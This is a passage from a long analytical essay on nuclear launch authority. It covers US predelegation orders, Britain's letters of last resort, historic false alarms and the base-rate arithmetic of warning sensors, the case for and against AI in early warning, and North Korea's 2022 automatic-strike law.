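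He also refused to accept the section on retaliation until it specified how a commander would authenticate an attack. He recalled Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, which some listeners mistook for news of a real invasion, and insisted that a commander must in fact know that a nuclear attack had hit the continental United States. He asked for the word "clearly" in the sentence about urgency at this meeting.

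The staff had found other problems. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country or to major US forces. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, asked what it meant to let a commander assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc, when a Middle Eastern country might have sent it. He also noticed that the draft let commanders strike attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory. With long-range weapons, commanders could use that permission to retaliate as well as to defend.

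By December the drafters had narrowed the text, but Eisenhower was still uneasy. He asked whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. Eisenhower thought there was "an infinite variety of conditions possible" and cited the Japanese air attack that sank the American gunboat USS *Panay* in China in 1937 as the sort of incident that should not grow into a major attack. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Deputy Defence Secretary Donald Quarles replied that the letter set out only principles and that each commander's own instructions would cover such contingencies.

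Eisenhower dropped the matter after receiving that assurance. The declassified parts of the later orders give it little support, since they limit nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity", which is no more specific than the principles. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the 2001 releases, a commander could respond to an assault on major forces with nuclear weapons only if the enemy showed an "evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective". That condition would rule out a nuclear response to an incident like the *Panay* if the commander judged the enemy's intention correctly during a battle.

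### How long the practice lasted

Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, so they were in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". In January 1963, after the crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told officials that a commander might confuse an accidental launch or explosion with an all-out attack. McNamara concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest", yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions, for reasons not given in the public documents.

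The most serious fault came to light four years later. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told Johnson on 14 October 1968 that the standing orders, by then code-named Furtherance, required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack while the president was dead or missing. This applied even if the attack was small, accidental, or conventional. Clifford proposed permitting a limited response against one country and answering conventional attacks with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

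*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) suggests that the 1964 instructions lacked an explicit provision to spare China if the Soviet Union attacked. Nobody seems to have decided that the United States should strike China in that case. Bundy's summary for Johnson that year mentions only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation, so Johnson may not have known what the orders he had approved would do.

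It could also be unclear which officials had to be unreachable before a commander could act. Burr describes notes of a March 1964 briefing in which authority passed from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara. There was no vice president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line for the presidency. A commander who had failed to reach McNamara might have believed he had exhausted the list while a lawful president was still alive.

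The documents show that predelegation ran from 1956 to at least 1968. Blair's studies indicate that it continued through at least the late 1980s, according to the National Security Archive. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair wrote that President Clinton quietly rolled it back around 1993. But when the first documents came out in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. No public record shows whether any remain today.

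Outsiders could not have checked the limits while they were in force. Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation during the campaign, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. The National Security Archive reports that Bundy advised a public statement in case Eisenhower accused the White House of deception, but that Johnson never corrected the record. Scholars first wrote about the instructions in the early 1980s.

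### Britain's letters of last resort

After a briefing on the damage a Trident missile can do, a new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's Trident submarines. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) explains that a crew will open its letter only if it determines that Britain has suffered an attack and that no orders are coming. According to UK Defence Journal, the letter sits in a safe inside another safe in the control room. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

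The prime minister also names an alternative decision-maker, and the letter applies only if both are dead, according to Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort*. The captain has to establish this while submerged. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes attempts, by more than one method, to pick up transmissions from several levels of the navy and the defence ministry. The best-known check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, and especially whether it is airing new episodes of its morning news programme, *Today*, since a looped recording would not prove that anyone was alive.

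As with Perimeter, a loss of communications can falsely suggest that the government has been destroyed. Submarines reportedly went on nuclear alert briefly in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. Military links can also fail while the British government is still in place. Campbell (2026), in *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, reported the destruction of a Trident relay system and said the defence ministry would not clarify whether weather or sabotage was the cause.

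Time is the main protection against such mistakes. The captain reportedly has to wait a set period, rumoured to be a few days, before opening the safe. A hidden submarine can wait because its missiles will survive the delay. Strategic Air Command's bombers stood on airfields that an attacker would have tried to destroy, so its commander had a reason to hurry that a British captain doesn't have.

*The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC documentary, gave four options for the letter: it may order the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under American or Australian command. Only the third lets the captain decide whether to fire. If the order is to retaliate, the prime minister has already made that decision, before anyone knew who would attack or why, and the captain's main task is to establish that the condition for retaliation has been met.

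Very little of this is official. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham was replacing Keir Starmer, the defence ministry said in reply to an information request that it held no record of the options. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the ministry referred the request to the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters. Both departments have said that they do not keep old letters, so historians, who eventually obtained parts of Eisenhower's instructions, will probably never read a British prime minister's.

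James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said that if deterrence had failed and it had seemed necessary to fire, "then I would have done it". Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would have found it very difficult. Forces News also states that John Major, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown told the BBC that their instructions ruled out nuclear use against civilian targets. That claim needs caution because, according to other accounts, only the prime minister who wrote a letter knows its contents. The Thin Pinstriped Line blog post *the bomber will always get through* (2024) argues that the letters are far less important than people suppose.

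### Coded locks

An advance order gives permission to use a weapon, but the officer must also be able to use it. Permissive action links, the coded locks on most US nuclear weapons, control that ability. They became more important as civilians lost physical possession of the bombs. By the 1961 fiscal year, less than 10 per cent of the American stockpile remained with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, according to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. The titles in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* show that the White House ordered locks for nuclear weapons in NATO in June 1962, gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963 and considered a lock for the Minuteman missile that August.

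A lock conflicts with an advance order because the lock prevents anyone from firing without a code from higher up, and the order is meant for when nobody higher up can send one. If only the president holds the code, killing the president makes the order useless. If commanders receive the code in advance, they can carry out the order, but the lock no longer restrains them, though it still restrains their subordinates and thieves.

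Navies mostly settled this conflict in favour of being able to fire. American ballistic missile submarines went through the Cold War without permissive action links, and British Trident submarines have none. A submarine is hard to reach by radio even in peacetime, and after an attack the unlocking code might never arrive. These navies relied instead on procedures that require several crew members to act together. The procedures prevent a captain from launching alone, but if the whole crew wrongly believed its government was dead, no lock would stop them from launching.

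A lock, like the code checks on a launch order, does not test whether the attack is real. Codes can also outlast the permission to use them. Blair wrote that when Clinton cut back predelegation, the military kept the codes distributed under earlier arrangements.

### A written condition in human hands

An officer can interpret "grave necessity", though the phrase would be useless as a line of code. If the line to Washington was dead, the Atlantic commander could try another one, ask an allied headquarters or turn on a radio. A British captain can wait to see whether *Today* comes back on the air, and either officer can refuse. Eisenhower also asked the Pentagon's Thomas Gates to meet the commanders in person so that they would be of "one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. He was relying on them to recognise another *Panay* even if the instructions didn't describe it.

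An ordinary program can have a timer and extra sensors, but these deal only with the doubts its designers foresaw. A more capable AI system could interpret a vague instruction, look for more evidence and decline to act. It would then exercise the commander's discretion, and the limit on nuclear use would depend on the system's judgement instead of the written condition.

The Furtherance orders are a hard test of the argument for leaving launch decisions to people rather than machines. If a machine had carried them out in 1967, a single accidental Soviet missile that killed the president could have led to a full attack on China. A human commander might have seen that this was absurd and held back, but only by disobeying. The orders were meant to make retaliation certain, and a government that relies on its officers to disobey bad orders can't be certain they will carry out good ones.

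People under pressure also make mistakes, and some exceed their orders. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war planning, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that Admiral Harry Felt, the head of the Pacific Command, was out of contact with Washington for part of almost every day because communications with Hawaii kept failing. Felt passed his emergency authority down to the next level of command, whose ships and bases also regularly lost contact with Hawaii. Eisenhower had wanted to approve any such step personally. If Ellsberg was right, this delegation loosened the limit on who could start a nuclear war, though no one intended to break it.

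A smaller incident involved General Earle Partridge, who as head of the Continental Air Defense Command had the authority to fire nuclear anti-aircraft weapons. In 1957 Partridge had told a magazine that his command could use them without consulting anyone. The Pentagon later issued an order to stop discussing the subject, but Partridge disregarded it, saying its wording left unclear whether it applied to his command. No weapon was involved, and Quarles sympathised, but a senior officer with predelegated nuclear authority had interpreted an ambiguous restriction in the way that let him keep talking.

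Planning could also go further than the president knew. In 1968 the military prepared for possible nuclear use in Vietnam, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes how officials let the preparations advance without Johnson's full knowledge. Johnson stopped them when he found out, but a president could not do that in the war advance orders are meant for, because he would be neither alive nor in contact with his commanders.

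A machine would not have delegated its authority to a subordinate, as Felt did. But it would have registered the president as out of reach for part of almost every day, and it would not have accounted for this being normal in Hawaii unless its designers had included that fact.

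## False alarms and the recognition of a real attack

A rule that allows nuclear use only in an extreme case depends on recognising that case. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so the evidence on how well warning systems would recognise one comes mostly from false alarms. The best documented occurred in the United States in November 1979 and June 1980, in the Soviet Union in September 1983, and in Russia in January 1995.

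Officers dismissed most false signals long before they became alarms of this kind. In the American system of the time, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference" when a detection was ambiguous. If the head of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, thought there might be a threat, senior officers joined a threat assessment conference. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), lists 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, 147 about possible threats to North America, four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

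### Two faults at NORAD

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. In an explanation for President Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers noticed that the infrared satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the false data was live for three.

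The data came from a simulated Soviet strike that NORAD was using to test its computers and that somehow reached the live display. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Both may be right if the warning reached the crews but did not lead anyone to raise their alert level.

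The second alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Duty officers phoned NORAD, whose own screens showed no launches. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon after the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them attack warnings with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending. Hart and Goldwater report that staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no pattern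 that an attack would produce, and the attack data differed from post to post. On 6 June the fault came back while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a call at three in the morning and told that 2,200 Soviet missiles were coming. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he was told in another call that the report was wrong. The National Security Archive followed Gates in dating this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because the November alarm happened later in the morning, and the chip fault behind the June alarm, which turned zeros into twos, could have produced the number 2,200.

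If the June date is right, Brzezinski came closest to waking the president over the alarm that the watch officers found easier to dismiss. The officers could see the numbers changing erratically, but Brzezinski heard only a total over the telephone.

### Sunlight and a research rocket

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the new Soviet Oko satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out the probable cause. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. The satellite's shallow viewing angle, which its designers had chosen to keep reflected sunlight out, let it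 in that night.

According to the London think tank Chatham House, Petrov found that readings from other satellites matched the first, and that the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The rating made him suspicious, because the system should not have been able to rate a warning that highly in those conditions. Bad weather ruled out a visual check, and no radar had confirmed the launches. He also reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles from one base. After several minutes he reported a false alarm, though he later said the odds had been 50–50. It took 23 minutes to learn that nothing had happened, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017).

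If other satellites did confirm the first one's warning, they added little evidence of an attack. They followed similar orbits and viewed the same missile fields from a similar angle, so the same sunlight could have caused false alarms in all of them. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the fields from a very different direction.

The popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on warning. Podvig rejects that assumption on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), in line with his account of Soviet policy. Forden is less confident, and thinks Soviet leaders might have launched by mistake if the sunlight had caused false detections of hundreds of missiles instead of five.

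The sensors worked on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, saw a rocket climbing off the Norwegian coast that resembled an American Trident missile. They feared that it would explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified its neighbours by letter on 21 December, but the letter never reached the radar crews. Within minutes, the operators saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

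Accounts still conflict on how far up the alarm went. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) presents the competing accounts. One former CIA officer called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig rated it 3 out of 10, doubted that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after.

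The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 suggest opposite rules about how many missiles should count as an attack. In 1983, Petrov was right to think that five missiles were too few for a real attack. But a system that required more than five would have ignored a single missile fired to blind Russia's radars, which is what Russian radar crews were worried about in 1995.

### Would a programmed trigger have fired?

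For each alarm, the answer depends on which data the trigger condition used. The table compares three possible designs.

| Alarm | Trigger uses the processed warning display | Trigger needs satellites and radars to agree | Trigger needs nuclear explosions on home soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Yes: it showed a mass attack | No: neither had detected anything | No |
| June 1980 | Yes at Strategic Air Command, once the count passed the threshold; no at NORAD | No | No |
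| September 1983 | Yes, unless it required more than five missiles | No: no radar confirmed the launches | No |
| January 1995 | Yes, if it accepted a single missile | Probably not: the satellites were watching American missile fields | No |

The middle design looks safe partly because of hindsight. NORAD's computers were built to combine satellite and radar data, so an engineer in 1978 could reasonably have taken their output as proof that both had detected an attack. In November 1979, the computers showed a simulated attack. The trigger would have fired unless it took its data directly from the sensors, as the officers did when they checked.

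Waiting for explosions, as Perimeter does, would have prevented a launch in all four cases, but a state that fears losing its silos or leaders in the first hits may be unwilling to wait.

Officials and scholars have drawn different lessons from the American alarms. Brown told Carter that the system put "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes", and Hart and Goldwater agreed that the human part had worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thought circumstances mattered more. If the false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, he argued, nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Sagan's argument is stronger. The officers did well, but in peacetime, when a surprise attack already seemed unlikely. The record also cannot include an alarm that fooled everybody,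 because such an alarm would probably have ended in a war.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even a very good sensor can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm if real attacks are rare enough. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of the actual risk.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 10,000 each year, that a serious false alarm occurs once a decade, and that the sensor detects 99% of real attacks. Let *p* be the chance of an attack over some period, *d* the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and *f* the number of false alarms expected over the same period. While *p* and *f* are small, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly

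*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + *f*)

Over a million years, the sensor would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise 100,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

A second sensor might also detect 99% of attacks and wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000. If its errors were independent of the first sensor's, it would remove all but 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. But if 5% of false alarms had a cause that fools both sensors, those 5,000 would all get through, along with 95 others that the second sensor confirmed by coincidence.

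| Arrangement | Real attacks reported | False alarms reported | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors, 5% of false alarms with a shared cause | 98 | 5,095 | 2% |

In the last case, a machine that launched whenever both sensors agreed would start about 50 wars by mistake for each real attack it answered. Improving the second sensor would barely help. Even if it never gave a false alarm by coincidence, the 5,000 alarms with a shared cause would remain. Past false alarms show how such causes can arise. In 1979 a single computer produced the whole false picture, and in 1983 one alignment of the sun could have affected several satellites. In 1995 the rocket was real, so additional radars would have detected it too.

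One serious false alarm a decade is also a low estimate. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. The first began when a radar misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The GAO thought that NORAD had fixed the faults of November and June, but that radar errors could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". The GAO's later testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, found that false events had not stopped.

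Suppose that a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 for one month, while false alarms keep coming at the old rate. An alarm from one sensor is then real about 54% of the time, and an alarm from two sensors with the 5% shared cause is real about 96% of the time. On these numbers, the machine looks trustworthy when a state would want to switch it on.

The 1 in 100 is a human guess, though, and no sensor can measure it. If the true chance that month were 1 in 10,000, the same two-sensor alarm would be real only about 19% of the time. Crises can also produce extra false alarms, because forces move, staffs hold exercises and crews run equipment in unusual ways. Greater fear among leaders does not lower the machine's rate of mistaken launches. The alarm in Petrov's bunker came less than four weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner. Chatham House argues that years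 of fearing an unprovoked attack had made such a warning more believable.

Extra conditions also cause missed attacks. If a launch requires five separate conditions, and each registers 99% of real attacks, the system misses about 5% of them. An attacker will try to increase that share by destroying or jamming the sensors. If each condition then registers only 90% of attacks, the system misses about 41%. Designers can reduce the misses by accepting, for example, any two of three signals. If each signal registers 90% of attacks, that system misses about 3%, but any of three pairs of signals could then cause a false alarm by being wrong together.

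### No attacks to learn from

Machine-learning systems learn to classify things from examples. There are many examples of missile launches, including tests, space launches and the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, all of which American satellites detected, according to Forden. But because there has never been a nuclear missile attack, a model trained only on the historical record could get a perfect score by classifying every launch as not a nuclear attack.

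Developers would therefore have to add simulated attacks, which reflect what planners expect an enemy to do. This could make the model most confident about its worst errors. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how, on 9 November 1979, operators saw clear signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. The signs were so clear because the data came from a simulation. A model trained on similar simulations would probably have immediately classified the data as a real attack.

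The Soviet Union had a related problem with VRYAN, a programme named after the Russian abbreviation for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, started it in 1981 to look for signs that the United States was preparing a first strike. Chatham House, which calls it Operation RYaN, found that its reports were often inflated and inaccurate, and that they made the leadership want more of them. The programme was based on the assumption that an attack was coming, so anything unusual counted as evidence of one. A quiet month did little to refute the assumption, since the attack might be planned for later.

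In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union saw a threat that did not exist and raised the alert of some of its forces, and American warning systems failed to flag the change. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, heard of unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising the Western alert in response, acting on instinct and against standard procedure. A 1990 report by a presidential intelligence board, covered in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

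Modern software could search far more material than the KGB's officers could. But if analysts choose the warning signs and label the examples on the assumption that an attack is coming, the software's results will reflect that assumption too, although it will produce them faster and attach a number to them.

### The case for AI in early warning

The United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI could make warnings more accurate. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025),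 in *Out of the Loop*, summarise the argument that earlier and more accurate detection would also give leaders more time to think.

The historical alarms support part of this. Software that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data might have caught the 1979 error in a second instead of a minute. According to Forden and colleagues, by 2000 Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural events that can fool its satellites, and a classifier could learn from that data. The 1995 alarm may be the best argument for AI, because a system with access to diplomatic mail could have matched Norway's letter to the rocket almost immediately. The June 1980 alarm is a weaker argument, because NORAD fixed that problem with ordinary error checks and a screen that showed its outgoing messages.

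Even a large reduction in false alarms can leave a launch trigger unsafe. If AI cut false alarms tenfold in the one-sensor example, an alarm would be real about 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. That would greatly help an officer who must decide whether to wake the president, but a machine that launched on every alarm would still be wrong about 99 times in 100.

AI could also create a new shared cause of error. In 1980 the command posts received some satellite and radar data directly, as well as NORAD's processed version, and they caught the error by comparing the two. If a single model interpreted the data from every sensor and the command posts saw only its conclusions, they could not make that comparison. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that small errors could spread in this way through connected systems. He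 accepts that AI could improve early warning but thinks the risks of speeding up decisions or reducing the human role probably outweigh the benefits. Models outside the nuclear system could also introduce errors, since leaders may rely on intelligence reports without knowing that AI helped to write them.

Automation bias makes such errors harder to catch. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, points out that leaders under stress are prone to this bias, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Agahi gives an example from conventional war. The US military used AI to help identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and on 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. Agahi treats the strike as a warning against acting on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

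Greater accuracy may make the bias worse. Petrov doubted the Oko system because it was new and he knew its faults, having spent weeks debugging its main computer. American officers in 1979 got practice from assessing dozens of possible threats a year. If AI removed nearly all of those, officers might go a whole career without seeing the system make a serious mistake, and would have little reason to suspect one. Commanders could make up for some of this with unannounced drills, but a simulated attack fed into a warning centre can be mistaken for a real one, as happened at NORAD in 1979.

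The other main objection is deception. An enemy, unlike a cloud or a faulty chip, can adapt to the system it is trying to fool. Shanahan expects adversaries to manipulate the signs that analysts watch for, using fake audio or video of leaders and disinformation written by language models. A third country or an armed group might want to make one nuclear power believe that another was attacking it.

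An attacker might also use false alarms to hide a real strike. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after officers had decided that the June 1980 data were false. The senators asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. An enemy who could cause such bursts might repeat them until the defenders learned to ignore them or added so many conditions to the trigger that it failed to respond to the real attack.

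## North Korea's law on automatic nuclear strikes

North Korea has published its plan for an automatic nuclear strike in a law, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, unanimously passed the law on 8 September 2022, according to *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* from IFANS, a South Korean government institute. Under the law, an attack that endangers nuclear command and control leads to a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". In 2026 a new constitution gave North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, the power to delegate the use of nuclear weapons, and many news reports confused the constitution with the 2022 law.

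### The 2022 law

North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, announced the law in *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). It replaced a 2013 law that mainly justified having nuclear weapons. As Kurata points out in *North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly Adopts Nuclear Use Law* (2023), the new law is mainly about using them.

Article 3 puts the nuclear forces under the sole command of the president of the State Affairs Commission, a post that Kim holds. A "state nuclear forces command organization", whose members Kim appoints, helps him make and carry out decisions. Under the article's last clause, if the command and control system is "placed in danger" by an attack from hostile forces, a nuclear strike follows "according to the operation plan decided in advance". The targets include the starting point of the provocation and the enemy's command. Davenport (2022) notes in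 *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the automatic strike was new.

Article 6 separately lists five conditions for using nuclear weapons, which CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* sets out.

| Condition for use | Is an imminent attack enough? | Must the state's survival be at stake? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | Yes | No: a small attack would qualify |
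| Nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command body | Yes | No: the leaders' survival is enough |
| Lethal military attack on important strategic targets | Yes | No |
| Operational need to stop a war from expanding and to seize the initiative | No attack on these targets is needed | No |
| Catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state and the safety of the people | Not limited to attacks | Yes, on the usual reading |

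Only the fifth condition mentions the state's existence. Jun Bong-geun, a South Korean scholar, argues in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that even this condition could cover a crisis with domestic political or economic causes. The fourth condition would let North Korea use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war. Kurata connects it to a plan to strike American bases early in a conflict with South Korea to make the United States hesitate to send more forces.

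Article 6 permits nuclear use but leaves the decision to Kim. Because the automatic clause in Article 3 gives him no choice, its wording matters more to whether an automatic strike could be limited to threats to the state's survival.

### What could set it off

The North Korean clause can apply when the command system is in danger but still working. Perimeter's crew may act only after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, and the clause requires neither. A conventional missile that hit one of several command bunkers could meet its condition while Kim was unhurt and in touch with his forces. Read literally, the clause would then require a strike whether or not Kim wanted one, which is hard to reconcile with his sole command. The drafters were probably thinking of a situation in which Kim could not give orders, but their wording is broader.

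It is also unclear what belongs to the command and control system. It presumably includes Kim, since the law gives him "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, and the cables, radios and computers that carry his orders. A cyberattack that cut off a missile unit from headquarters could endanger the system without hurting anyone. Whether it met the condition would depend on whether officers regarded it as an attack by hostile forces.

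The clause's main limit is that it requires an attack. If Kim died of a heart attack, or a storm brought down a radio mast, the condition would not be met. But an officer who lost contact with headquarters during a crisis would probably suspect an attack. Kurata reads the clause more broadly, as allowing a strike in response to signs of an attack that has not yet begun. The wording doesn't support that reading, because the danger has to result from an attack. Article 6 does cover imminent attacks, though officers under pressure might not distinguish between the two articles.

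The word "immediately" in the law rules out a waiting period like those that British submarine captains reportedly observe and that, by one account, Perimeter allows. Jun notes that the law also requires weapons to be ready to launch on order "in any conditions and circumstances". He expects the automatic clause to make the use of nuclear weapons by accident, miscalculation or miscommunication much more likely.

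The law's instructions about targets may conflict, because planners have to choose the targets in advance but can't know the starting point of an attack until it happens. South Korea has been investing in stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles for strikes on the North, so the starting point could be a patch of sea or a runway the aircraft have already left. The starting point of a cyberattack might be unknown. The plan probably lists likely sources, such as bases in South Korea, in which case North Korea would strike them even if the attack had come from somewhere else.

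### A machine or a standing order

Most of the evidence suggests that "automatically" in the law refers to officers acting on a standing order rather than to a machine. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly*, published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, compares several ways Kim could ensure retaliation. In the "automatic" model, which it finds closest to the law, Kim prepares or records an order in advance, and military commanders receive it when he fears that an attack is about to remove him. They then launch the available weapons from sites, and at targets, that planners have already chosen.

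On this reading, the strike is automatic in that it needs no further political decision, but people still carry it out. 38 North compares the law with Perimeter but concludes that the law points to "humans in the loop", because the command organisation takes part in the whole process. It also interprets the plan as giving surviving leaders no role in reviewing the order. If so, the arrangement is closer to the old American advance orders than to Perimeter, but it gives the commander less discretion than those orders did.

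Kim has political reasons to avoid the alternatives. He could name a successor who would take over nuclear command, but that person might become a rival. He could give generals conditional launch authority in advance (predelegation), but he has replaced his senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests that he doesn't trust them much. Kurata adds that central control of nuclear weapons helps the ruling party keep the army loyal, and doubts that Kim would hand that control to front-line commanders.

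Ankit Panda, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also expected people to be involved. Smith (2022), in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, quotes him as predicting "organizational steps" rather than a technical system. For instance, the party's First Secretary might confirm that Kim had died in a conflict and so authorise the release of nuclear weapons. That would give a successor a real decision, but 38 North found nothing in the law that passes launch authority to a successor. As with Perimeter's bunker crew, there is better evidence that someone would be present than that they could refuse.

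There is little evidence that a machine would launch the strikes. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* refers to an "automated nuclear strike system", but it also suggests that a planning department would send release codes directly to launch units, which would involve staff. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) reports that Kim called for AI in national defence at the 2026 party congress, but it does not connect this to nuclear launches. None of these analysts describes a North Korean sensor network like Perimeter's.

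*North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) describes drills in which North Korean forces simulate nuclear strikes, including checks that an order is genuine. The drills are consistent with a standing order to officers, but they are weak evidence of one, because units would need the same practice to carry out an ordinary order from Kim. Outsiders could learn more from how North Korea stores its warheads. If it keeps them apart from its missiles, which 38 North suggests as one way to prevent unauthorised use, people would have to assemble the weapons before any system could fire them. But Kim could order them assembled in a crisis, which would remove this obstacle when an automatic strike was most likely.

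### The 2026 constitution

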